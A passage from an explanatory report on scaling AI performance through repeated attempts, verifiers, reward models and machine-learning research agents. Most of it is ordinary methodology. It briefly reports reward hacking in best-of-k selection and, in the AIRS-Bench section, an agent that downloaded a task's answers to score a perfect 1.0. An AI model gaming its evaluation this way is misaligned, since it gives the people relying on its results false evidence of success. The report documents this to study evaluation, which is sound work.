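Changing the prompt or training without changing the model did less to reduce shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same style. Training one model twice with different random seeds gave two judges with a correlation of 0.36–0.39, and adding the second raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Reinforcement learning on preferences lowered the average correlation among six judges from 0.174 to 0.153, so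 it doesn't seem to be why frontier models make the same mistakes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made failures in programs less correlated. Reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and the gain depended much more on which models they combined than on the prompts.

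Giving agents different sources of information may work better than giving them different personas, since a new persona can't supply a missing fact. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect search engines and other tools to lower the correlation but did not test them. The closest evidence so far is the set of FrontierMath problems that had been solved only by ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web.

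## Picking the right attempt when the checker makes mistakes

A verifier can pick out a right answer that a vote would miss. But real verifiers also accept wrong answers, and running more attempts doesn't fix this.

### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose a system makes fresh attempts at one problem until its verifier accepts one, and then returns that attempt. Each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false positive rate. Each attempt therefore has three possible outcomes:

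- It is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt.
- It is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects it and the system tries again.

Because each new attempt starts afresh, earlier rejections don't affect the result. The probability that the accepted answer is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Take p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and the verifier accepts them all, but it also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. With the same verifier and p = 0.3, an accepted answer is right about 90% of the time.

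A larger budget only makes the verifier more likely to accept something. With p = 0.01, the system returns a right answer 1% of the time with one attempt, 8% with up to ten and 17% with up to a hundred. Beyond that it stays at 17%, while coverage, already 63% at a hundred attempts, keeps rising towards 100%.

The table shows how often an accepted answer is right when t = 1.

| False positive rate | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
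|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 31% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of accepted answers that are right depends mainly on how f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong attempts, compares with p, the rate at which the model's attempts are right. A verifier that accepts one wrong attempt in 20 is good enough for problems that the model usually solves, but on problems that it solves once in a hundred attempts, f has to be about 0.001 for accepted answers to be right 90% of the time. Rejecting right attempts does less damage. If f is 0, a low t (the rate at which the verifier accepts right attempts) only means that the system needs more attempts. If f is 0.05 and p is 0.01, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 9%.

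The limit applies to a system that returns the first attempt its verifier accepts. A system could instead take a majority vote among many accepted attempts, which is close to what AlphaCode did with the programs that passed the example tests.

### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this problem on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed many additional tests written by other researchers.

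One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or were too slow on large inputs.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. They may be right, but weaker models also have a lower p, so the formula predicts the same trend even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass.

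For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. These models can't match GPT-4o by resampling until a program passes, however many samples they draw. This limit depends on the tests, and a perfect verifier would remove it. Most of the effect came from the 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks on which more than 10% of passing programs were wrong.

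Using the same tests to select programs and to score them would have hidden the problem. Brown and colleagues' cost comparison has this weakness, since the tests that would select DeepSeek's successful attempts were also used to score them as successes.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm, for example by introducing a security flaw. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of tasks as easy, with an average p of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with an average p of 0.13, and the false positive rate was 0.25. These values give the following results when the system stops at the first program that passes.

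| Maximum attempts | Right program | Wrong program that passes | No program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The second attempt adds more right programs than wrong ones, but the third adds more wrong ones. By then the model has solved most of the easy tasks, and on the hard ones a passing program is right only 37% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one.

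The measured results were similar. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even if computing was free. When the harm was ten times the benefit, Stroebl and colleagues' mathematical model implies that almost none of the language models should attempt the tasks at all. When the harm was lower, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their false positives increased more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

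These experiments used models that are now old and human-written tests, which most users don't have for a new task. Stronger models have a higher p on these short tasks, which makes false positives rarer. But the same problem occurs on any harder task where p is low and the tests are incomplete.

### Why a larger k can make best-of-k worse

When a task has no pass-or-fail check, the attempt a reward model scores highest may be very good, or the model may have overrated it. The more attempts there are, the more likely it is that some score highly because of a flaw in the scoring.

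Suppose one attempt in a thousand is bad but has some feature, such as a confident tone, that gives it the top score. Best-of-k then returns such an attempt about 1% of the time with ten attempts, 63% of the time with a thousand, and almost always with ten thousand. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Errors in the score don't always make the result worse as the number of attempts grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a score equal to true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the score, so more attempts never lower the expected quality. For quality to fall, some of the highest scores must go to poor attempts.

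Gao and colleagues found that it does fall in practice. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict which of two responses the large one preferred. As k increased, the response chosen by a small model first improved and then got worse, according to the large one. The true gain followed the formula

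gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log k − (k − 1)/k)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and d measures how far selection moves the output away from what the language model normally produces. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

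Because d grows very slowly with k, the gain can also decline slowly after the peak. If the peak were at 1,000 attempts, then by the formula, increasing the number to 60,000 would only reduce the gain to 91% of its maximum.

A reward model trained on more data allows larger gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, up to 8,192 attempts per prompt, and 600 to 300,000 training comparisons. The largest true gain increased roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper limit on the gain by a factor of only about 1.4, and the number of attempts worth making grows roughly in proportion to M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, so the exact law is uncertain, but growth in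 proportion to M fitted badly. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' study used a reward model in place of people.

The same rise and fall occurs when answers are simply right or wrong. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a general reward model to choose answers to GSM8K word problems, and accuracy eventually declined as the number of attempts increased. They also proved that if right answers have probability p and the score's typical error is ε, in the worst case any method of choosing falls short of a perfect choice by at least about ε/(4√p). For example, with p = 0.01 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be 0.25. As with the accepted-answer formula, the verifier must be more accurate when right answers are rare.

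One remedy is to trust high scores less. Huang and colleagues designed a method that accepts attempts at random, where a higher score raises the chance of acceptance only up to a point. They proved that its results don't deteriorate as k grows, which best-of-k can't guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes tuning how strongly a system relies on the score. These methods prevent the decline, but they don't make the reward model better at recognising right answers.

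### Choosing with tests, several verifiers or an agent

In software, a model can write its own tests. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make ten separate attempts at each reported fault in SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt produced a change to the code and a test meant to fail before the change and pass after it. The system ran all ten tests on all ten changes and kept the three changes that passed the most tests. A further run of the model then wrote new tests to tell these three apart and chose one.

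This procedure fixed 57.4% of the faults, while choosing a change at random would have fixed 45.8%. At least one of the ten changes was right for 69.8% of the faults, so the procedure achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. Asking the model to read all ten changes and choose one worked less well than picking the change that passed the most tests, but the model did better than the test count once the tests had narrowed the choice to three.

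Another approach is to combine many weak verifiers. If two verifiers each have f = 0.05 and make independent mistakes, both accept only one in 400 wrong attempts. In the example with p = 0.01, requiring both to accept would raise the chance that the answer is right from 17% to 80%. But verifiers differ in accuracy and often make the same mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) therefore introduces Weaver, which estimates how much to trust each verifier.

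Weaver converts each verifier's score to a yes or no and discards the verifiers that look unreliable. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often each pair agrees. This requires very few known correct answers, only enough to estimate what share of attempts are right. The estimate assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently of one another, both among right attempts and among wrong ones. Finally, Weaver combines the votes using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to accurate verifiers.

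Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 reward models and language-model judges on one mathematics benchmark and three sets of exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B made 100 attempts at each question. Its first attempt was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the attempt Weaver chose was right 87.7% of the time. Choosing by the unweighted average of ten leading reward models' scores gave 69.1%, so Weaver's weighting of the scores mattered a great deal.

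The result may not hold for harder tasks. The three exam benchmarks have multiple-choice questions, on which a hundred attempts can easily include a correct guess. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of harder competition problems, where few attempts were correct. In one variant, Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped questions by the proportion of correct attempts, which a user without the answers would not know.

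A model can also check its own attempts. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that sampling many answers and having the model check each one lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-Preview on popular benchmarks. Comparing answers helped the model locate errors. But the paper also reports that frontier models of the time were weak at checking unless researchers set up the task carefully. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried a similar method with Llama 3.3 70B and got a score of 66.9%, slightly worse than taking the first attempt.

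Later systems check agents' work by running it. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a list of requirements from the task description without seeing the attempt, so the attempt can't influence the list. Other agents then test the finished work against each requirement, and ordinary software converts the results into a verdict. A check that can't run does not count as a pass.

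On 89 command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each, this verifier chose a right attempt on 80, out of the 86 where at least one attempt was right. The same model chose correctly on 74 when it scored only the written record of each attempt. The comparison favours the new method, though, because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place was right. The best published result from scoring the record was also higher than 74, at about 78, using a different model.

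The verifier also caught a wrong program that the benchmark had marked as correct. An agent had written the program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector quickly, but its shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices failed when rounding wiped out a small difference between very large numbers. The benchmark missed the error because it tested only ordinary random matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed.

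*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) introduced the method of scoring the record and used it to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 on a similar set of tasks. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%.

### Building an answer from all the attempts

Choosing one attempt discards whatever the others found. This matters for research questions, where one agent may find half of the evidence and another the rest. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses another agent, AggAgent, to combine the attempts. The full records of eight web-search attempts are too long for a model to read at once, so AggAgent starts with the eight final answers. It can then search any record for keywords and open the relevant steps to see what evidence supports a claim. Finally, it writes its own answer.

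The table compares each method's average results over six benchmarks for GLM-4.7-Flash, the smallest of the three models tested. The same model made the eight attempts and combined them.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.0 |
| Majority vote, where possible | 32.8 |
| Attempt with the highest stated confidence | 39.0 |
| New answer from a summary of each record | 41.2 |
| New answer from the eight final answers | 42.6 |
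| AggAgent | 47.9 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising every record added 41%. Its advantage was largest on long written answers. On a set of difficult medical questions, it scored 28.0, compared with 15.7 for the method that read only the final answers. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, it scored 56.0% compared with 53.3%, a difference of only four questions out of 150.

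Lee and colleagues also tried a version of AggAgent that had to return one of the eight existing answers. It did much worse on long reports, where different attempts had different strengths, but was often competitive on questions with short answers. *TRACE* (2026), a method for search agents, compares all the records and also returns an existing answer, which avoids another round of writing.

A method that writes a new answer can score higher than coverage. On one search benchmark, the stronger model MiniMax-M2.5 combined GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts and scored higher than GLM's coverage with eight attempts. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's own knowledge, but Lee and colleagues also found cases in which AggAgent produced a correct answer from attempts that were all wrong.

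The next table shows how much of the gap between the one-attempt score and coverage each method recovered. For CodeMonkeys, the one-attempt score is the score from choosing an attempt at random.

| Method and task | Attempts | One attempt | Method's result | Coverage | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, mathematics and exams | 100 | 68.4% | 72.2% | 91.9% | 16% |
| Self-verification, same questions | 100 | 68.4% | 66.9% | 91.9% | none |
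| Weaver, same questions | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| CodeMonkeys, software faults | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, command-line tasks | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| AggAgent, BrowseComp | 8 | 27% | 56% | 59% | 90% |
| AggAgent, Humanity's Last Exam | 8 | 25% | 37% | 51% | 48% |

Only the top three rows use the same questions and attempts, so only those rows can be used to compare the methods directly. AggAgent's two results show how much the task matters. A BrowseComp answer is hard to find but easy to confirm from a web page, while checking an answer to an expert exam question may be as hard as producing one.

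A more varied pool of attempts can also be harder to choose from. Ehrlich and colleagues combined the final submissions of five coding systems, which raised coverage to 80.8%. The submissions their selector chose fixed 66.2% of the faults, more than the best single system's 62.8%. Choosing at random would have fixed 60.9%, so the selector closed only about a quarter of the gap between random choice and the 80.8% coverage.

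### From proof checkers to human judgement

Verifiers differ in how often they accept wrong attempts, what kinds of work they can check and how many resources each check uses. The verifiers below are ordered from most to least suitable for very large numbers of attempts.

| Verifier | How a wrong attempt gets through | Cost of checking an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one | Computer time |
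| Tests written by people | The tests miss the fault | Computer time, once someone has written the tests |
| Tests written by a model, or an agent that runs checks | The model misreads the task or leaves out a test | A noticeable share of the cost of the attempt, or more |
| Reward model or language-model judge | The attempt looks right | From under 1% of the cost of the attempt to many times that cost |
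| Human judgement of research | The reader misses an error or misjudges the idea | Expert time |

A proof checker such as Lean, which OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof, has a false positive rate of practically zero for the statement it checks. A system can therefore run as many attempts as its compute budget allows, even if p is tiny. But someone has to state the problem correctly in formal language, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't handle every mathematical proof.

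Tests cover far more kinds of work, but their quality varies. Even tests that people wrote carefully produced the false positive rate of 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. Measured results, such as validation scores in machine learning contests, are also easy to obtain, but the best score among many entries may be partly due to luck.

Tests written by models cost more. In CodeMonkeys, writing the tests cost $440 and the final selection cost $132, together a quarter of the $2,292 total. Agents that run their own checks can also be slow. When Sun and colleagues let an agent consult their verifier while it worked, it solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. They did not test whether spending that time on more attempts would have worked as well.

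Reward models and language-model judges can assess almost any text, so they are the usual choice when no test exists. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a trade-off between these judges, which are flexible but make mistakes, and checking programs, which are reliable but narrow. To address it, the method has a language model write a small set of checking programs.

Judging attempts can also take more computation than making them. On one set of science questions, making 100 attempts and running all of Weaver's verifiers took about 35 times as much computation as making the attempts alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the computation used to make the attempts. They trained it on questions from the same benchmark, so it may do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

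A person is the final verifier for many research results. An expert can notice that an experiment answers the wrong question, which a test would miss. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe human evaluation as expensive, noisy and hard to scale. It may also take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so the false positive rate is hard to measure.

An automatic verifier can reduce how much people have to read, but it helps less on harder problems. Suppose it accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones, and an expert needs half an hour to judge each attempt that passes. If 1% of attempts are right, the expert reads about six for each right one, which takes three hours. If 0.01% are right, the expert reads about 500, which takes 250 hours.

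## Repeated attempts at machine learning research engineering tasks

Some research work takes little expert time to judge because a program can score the result. In machine learning engineering, an agent receives a dataset and a goal, such as predicting the magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule, and trains a model to do this as accurately as possible. The outcome is a score rather than a right or wrong answer, so another attempt can be worthwhile even after a good one. The agent can measure its own progress by holding back some labelled examples as validation data and testing each new version of its model on them. At the end, the benchmark scores one chosen version on test data that the agent has never seen.

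These attempts take hours and need the kind of chips used to train models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 tasks, so a single attempt at every task could use 1,800 GPU-hours. The agent tested most often made 36 attempts per task, whereas Brown and colleagues made 10,000 per problem in mathematics.

Within each attempt, the agent may train and test hundreds of versions before submitting one. Someone with more computing power can therefore start new attempts or keep improving existing versions.

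### The expected best of k scores

Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores x or less. If the runs are independent, the probability that all k of them score x or less is F(x)^k. With f as the density of the scores, the expected best is

E[best of k] = ∫ x · k · F(x)^(k−1) · f(x) dx

If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is the mean plus about 1.5 standard deviations for ten runs, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. If runs average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the expected best is 75 from ten runs, 85 from a hundred and 92 from a thousand. The first ten runs therefore raise the expected best 15 points above the mean, and the next 990 add another 17. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so a system whose runs all score about the same gains almost nothing from repetition.

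Other distributions give very different results for large k. The table shows how far the expected best lies above the mean, in standard deviations.

| Distribution of scores | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a hard cap | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Power law (share of runs above x falls as 1/x³) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 |

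A hard cap, such as 100% accuracy, stops the best score from growing much once a few runs get close to it. With a heavy tail, a rare run can be far better than all the others, so the best score keeps improving over a large number of runs. The four distributions give similar results for ten runs, so a handful of runs is little help in predicting what a thousand would achieve.

### From MLE-bench to the models of 2026

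MLE-bench consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its test score would have placed it high enough among the human entrants. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, for example, bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

Chan and colleagues got their best results with OpenAI's o1-preview running inside AIDE, a program that repeatedly asks a model to draft, debug or improve a solution. With this setup, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o went from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview with one. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won medals in about 77% of them, so differences in difficulty flatten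 this curve too.

These figures are coverage, so an entrant who had to pick one of the eight submissions would do worse. GPT-4o won medals in 11.8% of competitions with 100 hours for each, less than the 17.0% from six 24-hour attempts. But the long run had to choose its own submission, which complicates the comparison, and it sometimes lost a medal by replacing a good submission with a worse one. Giving GPT-4o a second GPU made no clear difference, and the model never tried to use the extra one in the logs that Chan and colleagues read.

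RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares agents with human experts on hand-crafted research engineering tasks. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists RE-Bench's requirements as 640 gigabytes of GPU memory and 8 to 32 hours. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents outperformed the experts when time was short but gained less than the experts did from extra time.

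Scores on MLE-bench have risen a lot since then. Much of the recent work uses MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-preview originally won medals in 35.2% of these. In *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), with one GPU and 12 hours per competition, GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3%, and GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 each won medals in 72.7%, a difference of one competition. When the models were run in general-purpose coding tools instead, GLM-5.3 scored 77.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%.

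Tam and colleagues' system also scored 72.7% on this set with GPT-6 Sol, but their agent received its competition score after each of its 100 iterations, unlike agents in the usual setup. In June 2025, *ML-Master* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reported a medal rate of 29.3% on the full set of 75 competitions.

There is a little more room for improvement on a selection of 30 competitions, most of medium complexity. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) won medals in 72.2% of runs on these after 24 hours and 76.7% after 72 hours, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs. The researchers warn that a longer search may simply give a model more chances to recall a winning solution, since many Kaggle solutions are public. Chan and colleagues had found no sign of such recall in GPT-4o, which did equally well when they disguised the competitions, but that result may not hold for newer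 models.

Benchmarks built from recent research are harder. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that an agent running Kimi-K3 beat the best published result on 26.7% of the 40 scientific tasks in NatureBench.

### Why the chosen version is worse than the best one

An agent uses validation scores to choose which version to submit, but these scores only estimate true quality. Suppose, as in Gao and colleagues' example, that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The version with the highest validation score then has an expected true quality 1.1 standard deviations above the mean with ten versions, 1.8 with a hundred and 2.3 with a thousand. The expected quality of the best version is 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. More versions still help, but the gap between the chosen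 version and the best one grows from about 0.45 standard deviations with ten versions to 0.95 with a thousand.

Toledo and colleagues measured how much agents lose on MLE-bench Lite by choosing submissions by validation score. Their agents, most of which ran DeepSeek R1, searched for 24 hours on one GPU and submitted the version with the highest validation score. Choosing the version with the highest test score instead would have raised their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Submitting the three versions with the highest validation scores and counting the best result would have raised them by about 10 points. AIDE's validation scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and then slipped slightly.

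Test scores are also partly luck, so picking the highest of many makes the best version look better than it is. No selection method could therefore gain the full 9 to 13 points.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted their solutions to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later found a different cause. Agents usually calculate their own validation scores and may split the data differently each time, so a mediocre version can get a high score from a lucky split. Bugs can do more damage, as in one case where faulty evaluation code gave perfect scores whatever the data and the search made no further progress.

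To test this explanation, they fixed the split in advance, hid the validation labels from the agents and had a separate program calculate every score. They measured results by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent beats. With these changes, an agent running Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. When agents scored themselves, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3. Choosing the final version with the same data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing with fresh data, which would not happen if overfitting were the main problem. The chosen version still ranked about 4 points below the best one.

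A high score can also come from cheating, which fixing the validation data does not prevent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of those 11. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published method.

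### Parallel experiments and repeated ideas

Kaggle competitions provide a clear problem and mostly reward careful tuning. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether agents could also come up with new methods. They took five award-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and gave agents the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison in each paper, but not the paper's own method. The agent had to devise a method that beat the older ones. In the main experiment, an agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

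| Task and measure | Mean of three runs | Best of three | Strongest older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (macro-F1) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Explaining time-series predictions (CPD) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning from replayed experience (return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 |

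The best of three runs was much better than the average, mostly because so many runs failed. On the materials-science task, two of the three runs produced no valid result, so the mean is exactly a third of the best score. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest older method. That run, on the time-series task, also beat the paper's own method on the measure in the table, though not on a second measure.

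When Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for running several experiments at once, its average score, as a fraction of the papers' own results, fell from 0.39 to 0.13. The size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison seems to rest on one run per task with the tool, but the logs show that the agent had trouble keeping track of parallel jobs. On the reinforcement learning task, it started three training jobs, saw empty logs and assumed that the jobs had failed. It cancelled them all after 52 minutes and scored zero. In another run, an agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that it had stalled.

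Starting again also produced few new ideas. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes, the methods had different names, but all of them combined small trainable additions to the model with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier classes. Repeated runs like these give the agent more chances to get one idea working but few to find a better one.

Better ideas might not have been enough, however. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the withheld paper, it still failed to match the older methods on the tasks they describe in detail. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, and performance usually levelled off after about nine hours. The models tested were from 2025. A later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 0.62 with a larger budget, so at least some of the failures came from weaknesses that newer models may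 not share.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents do better when their solutions are more varied. *FML-bench* (2025) tested agents on eight machine learning research problems and found that agents with more varied solutions tended to improve more. *FML-bench* (2026) used 18 tasks and found no significant association between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final performance.

### Search and parallel workers against plain restarts

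A search harness is the program around a model that decides which version of a solution to work on next. A greedy harness always picks the best version so far. Tree search sometimes goes back to a version it has explored less. Evolution keeps a population of versions, starts more often from the better ones and occasionally combines two. Plain restarts are best-of-k, where each run ignores all earlier versions.

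In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, the choice of search method mattered less than the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving solutions. With AIDE's original instructions, tree search and evolutionary search were no better than greedy search. Better instructions raised greedy search's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and switching from greedy search to tree search added only about 1.5 percentage points. *FML-bench* (2026) likewise found that a greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do better where many changes led to improvements, and broader search where few did. An agent that began greedily and broadened its search when progress stopped outperformed the six others in the study.

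None of these comparisons includes plain restarts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested them with eight GPUs, each running an agent that kept no memory after submitting a solution. The table compares these restarts with evolution, in which the agents drew on a shared population. All the agents ran Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Method | GPUs | Hours | Total GPU-hours | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 8 | 3 | 24 | 54.7 |
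| Evolution | 1 | 24 | 24 | 56.8 |
| Evolution | 8 | 3 | 24 | 59.9 |
| Evolution | 1 | 72 | 72 | 63.5 |
| Evolution | 4 | 24 | 96 | 71.2 |
| Restarts | 8 | 24 | 192 | 64.0 |
| Evolution | 8 | 24 | 192 | 71.8 |
| Evolution | 4 | 72 | 288 | 76.5 |
| Restarts | 8 | 72 | 576 | 65.2 |
| Evolution | 8 | 72 | 576 | 76.0 |

At 24 GPU-hours, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance because each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Restarts fell behind as compute increased. They gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, and after 576 GPU-hours they were only slightly ahead of a single GPU that had run evolution for 72 hours. Restarts use parallel hardware to finish sooner, but most of the extra work repeats what other runs have already done.

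Spreading evolution over several GPUs did not waste computing in this experiment. At the same number of GPU-hours, eight GPUs were 3.1 points ahead of one at 24 hours' worth and 7.5 points ahead at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that the larger number of simultaneous versions kept the search from getting stuck on one approach. They fitted this formula to the results for N workers after t hours:

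P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank. With base-10 logarithms, the fitted constants are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the formula gives the highest score when the number of workers, N, is about √(γC/β), so doubling the budget raises the best N by a factor of about 1.4. At 192 GPU-hours, the best choice would be ten workers running for 19 hours each. Refitting α and γ for Gemini 3.1 Pro changes this to four workers for 48 hours each.

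The formula fits the measured scores well overall, but it is a poor guide to much larger teams. It assumes that the score approaches 100 as workers are added without limit. It also predicts that going from four workers to eight adds about 4 points after either 24 or 72 hours, but the measured changes were +0.6 and −0.5. These differences are within the margin of error, but the experiment provides no evidence of a gain beyond four workers.

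Brilliantov and colleagues made a stricter comparison by giving every method the same resources on 29 competitions: one GPU, 24 hours and the same model, GLM 5.2. The four methods were restarts, greedy search, a tree search that balanced good versions against neglected ones, and a chain in which each session continued from the previous one. No method was significantly better than any other. The largest difference was tree search's lead of 2.7 percentile points over restarts (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +6.6). Restarts started well but improved more slowly later. They also had the largest gap between the chosen submission and the best one, at 6.8 points.

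This result is compatible with Hambardzumyan and colleagues' table, where restarts also did about as well as evolution at 24 GPU-hours. The advantage of shared work became clear only at several times that budget. Plain restarts are therefore a reasonable choice only for small budgets, at least on Kaggle competitions.

The simplest method did best in Brilliantov and colleagues' study. A single agent worked for the full 24 hours with no outside search program and decided for itself what to try next. It had a significantly higher medal rate than all four search methods, although its percentile rank was not clearly better than that of greedy or tree search. The submission it chose was on average only 1.9 points below its best submission, perhaps because it used the same validation code throughout.

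They also tried adding helpers to this agent on 14 of the competitions. In the parallel versions, three agents shared one machine, so the hardware cost stayed the same.

| Arrangement | Percentile rank, chosen submission | Percentile rank, best submission | Medal rate, chosen submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7% |
| One agent that can delegate to subagents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 45.2% |
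| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4% |
| Three agents that can send messages to one another | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3% |

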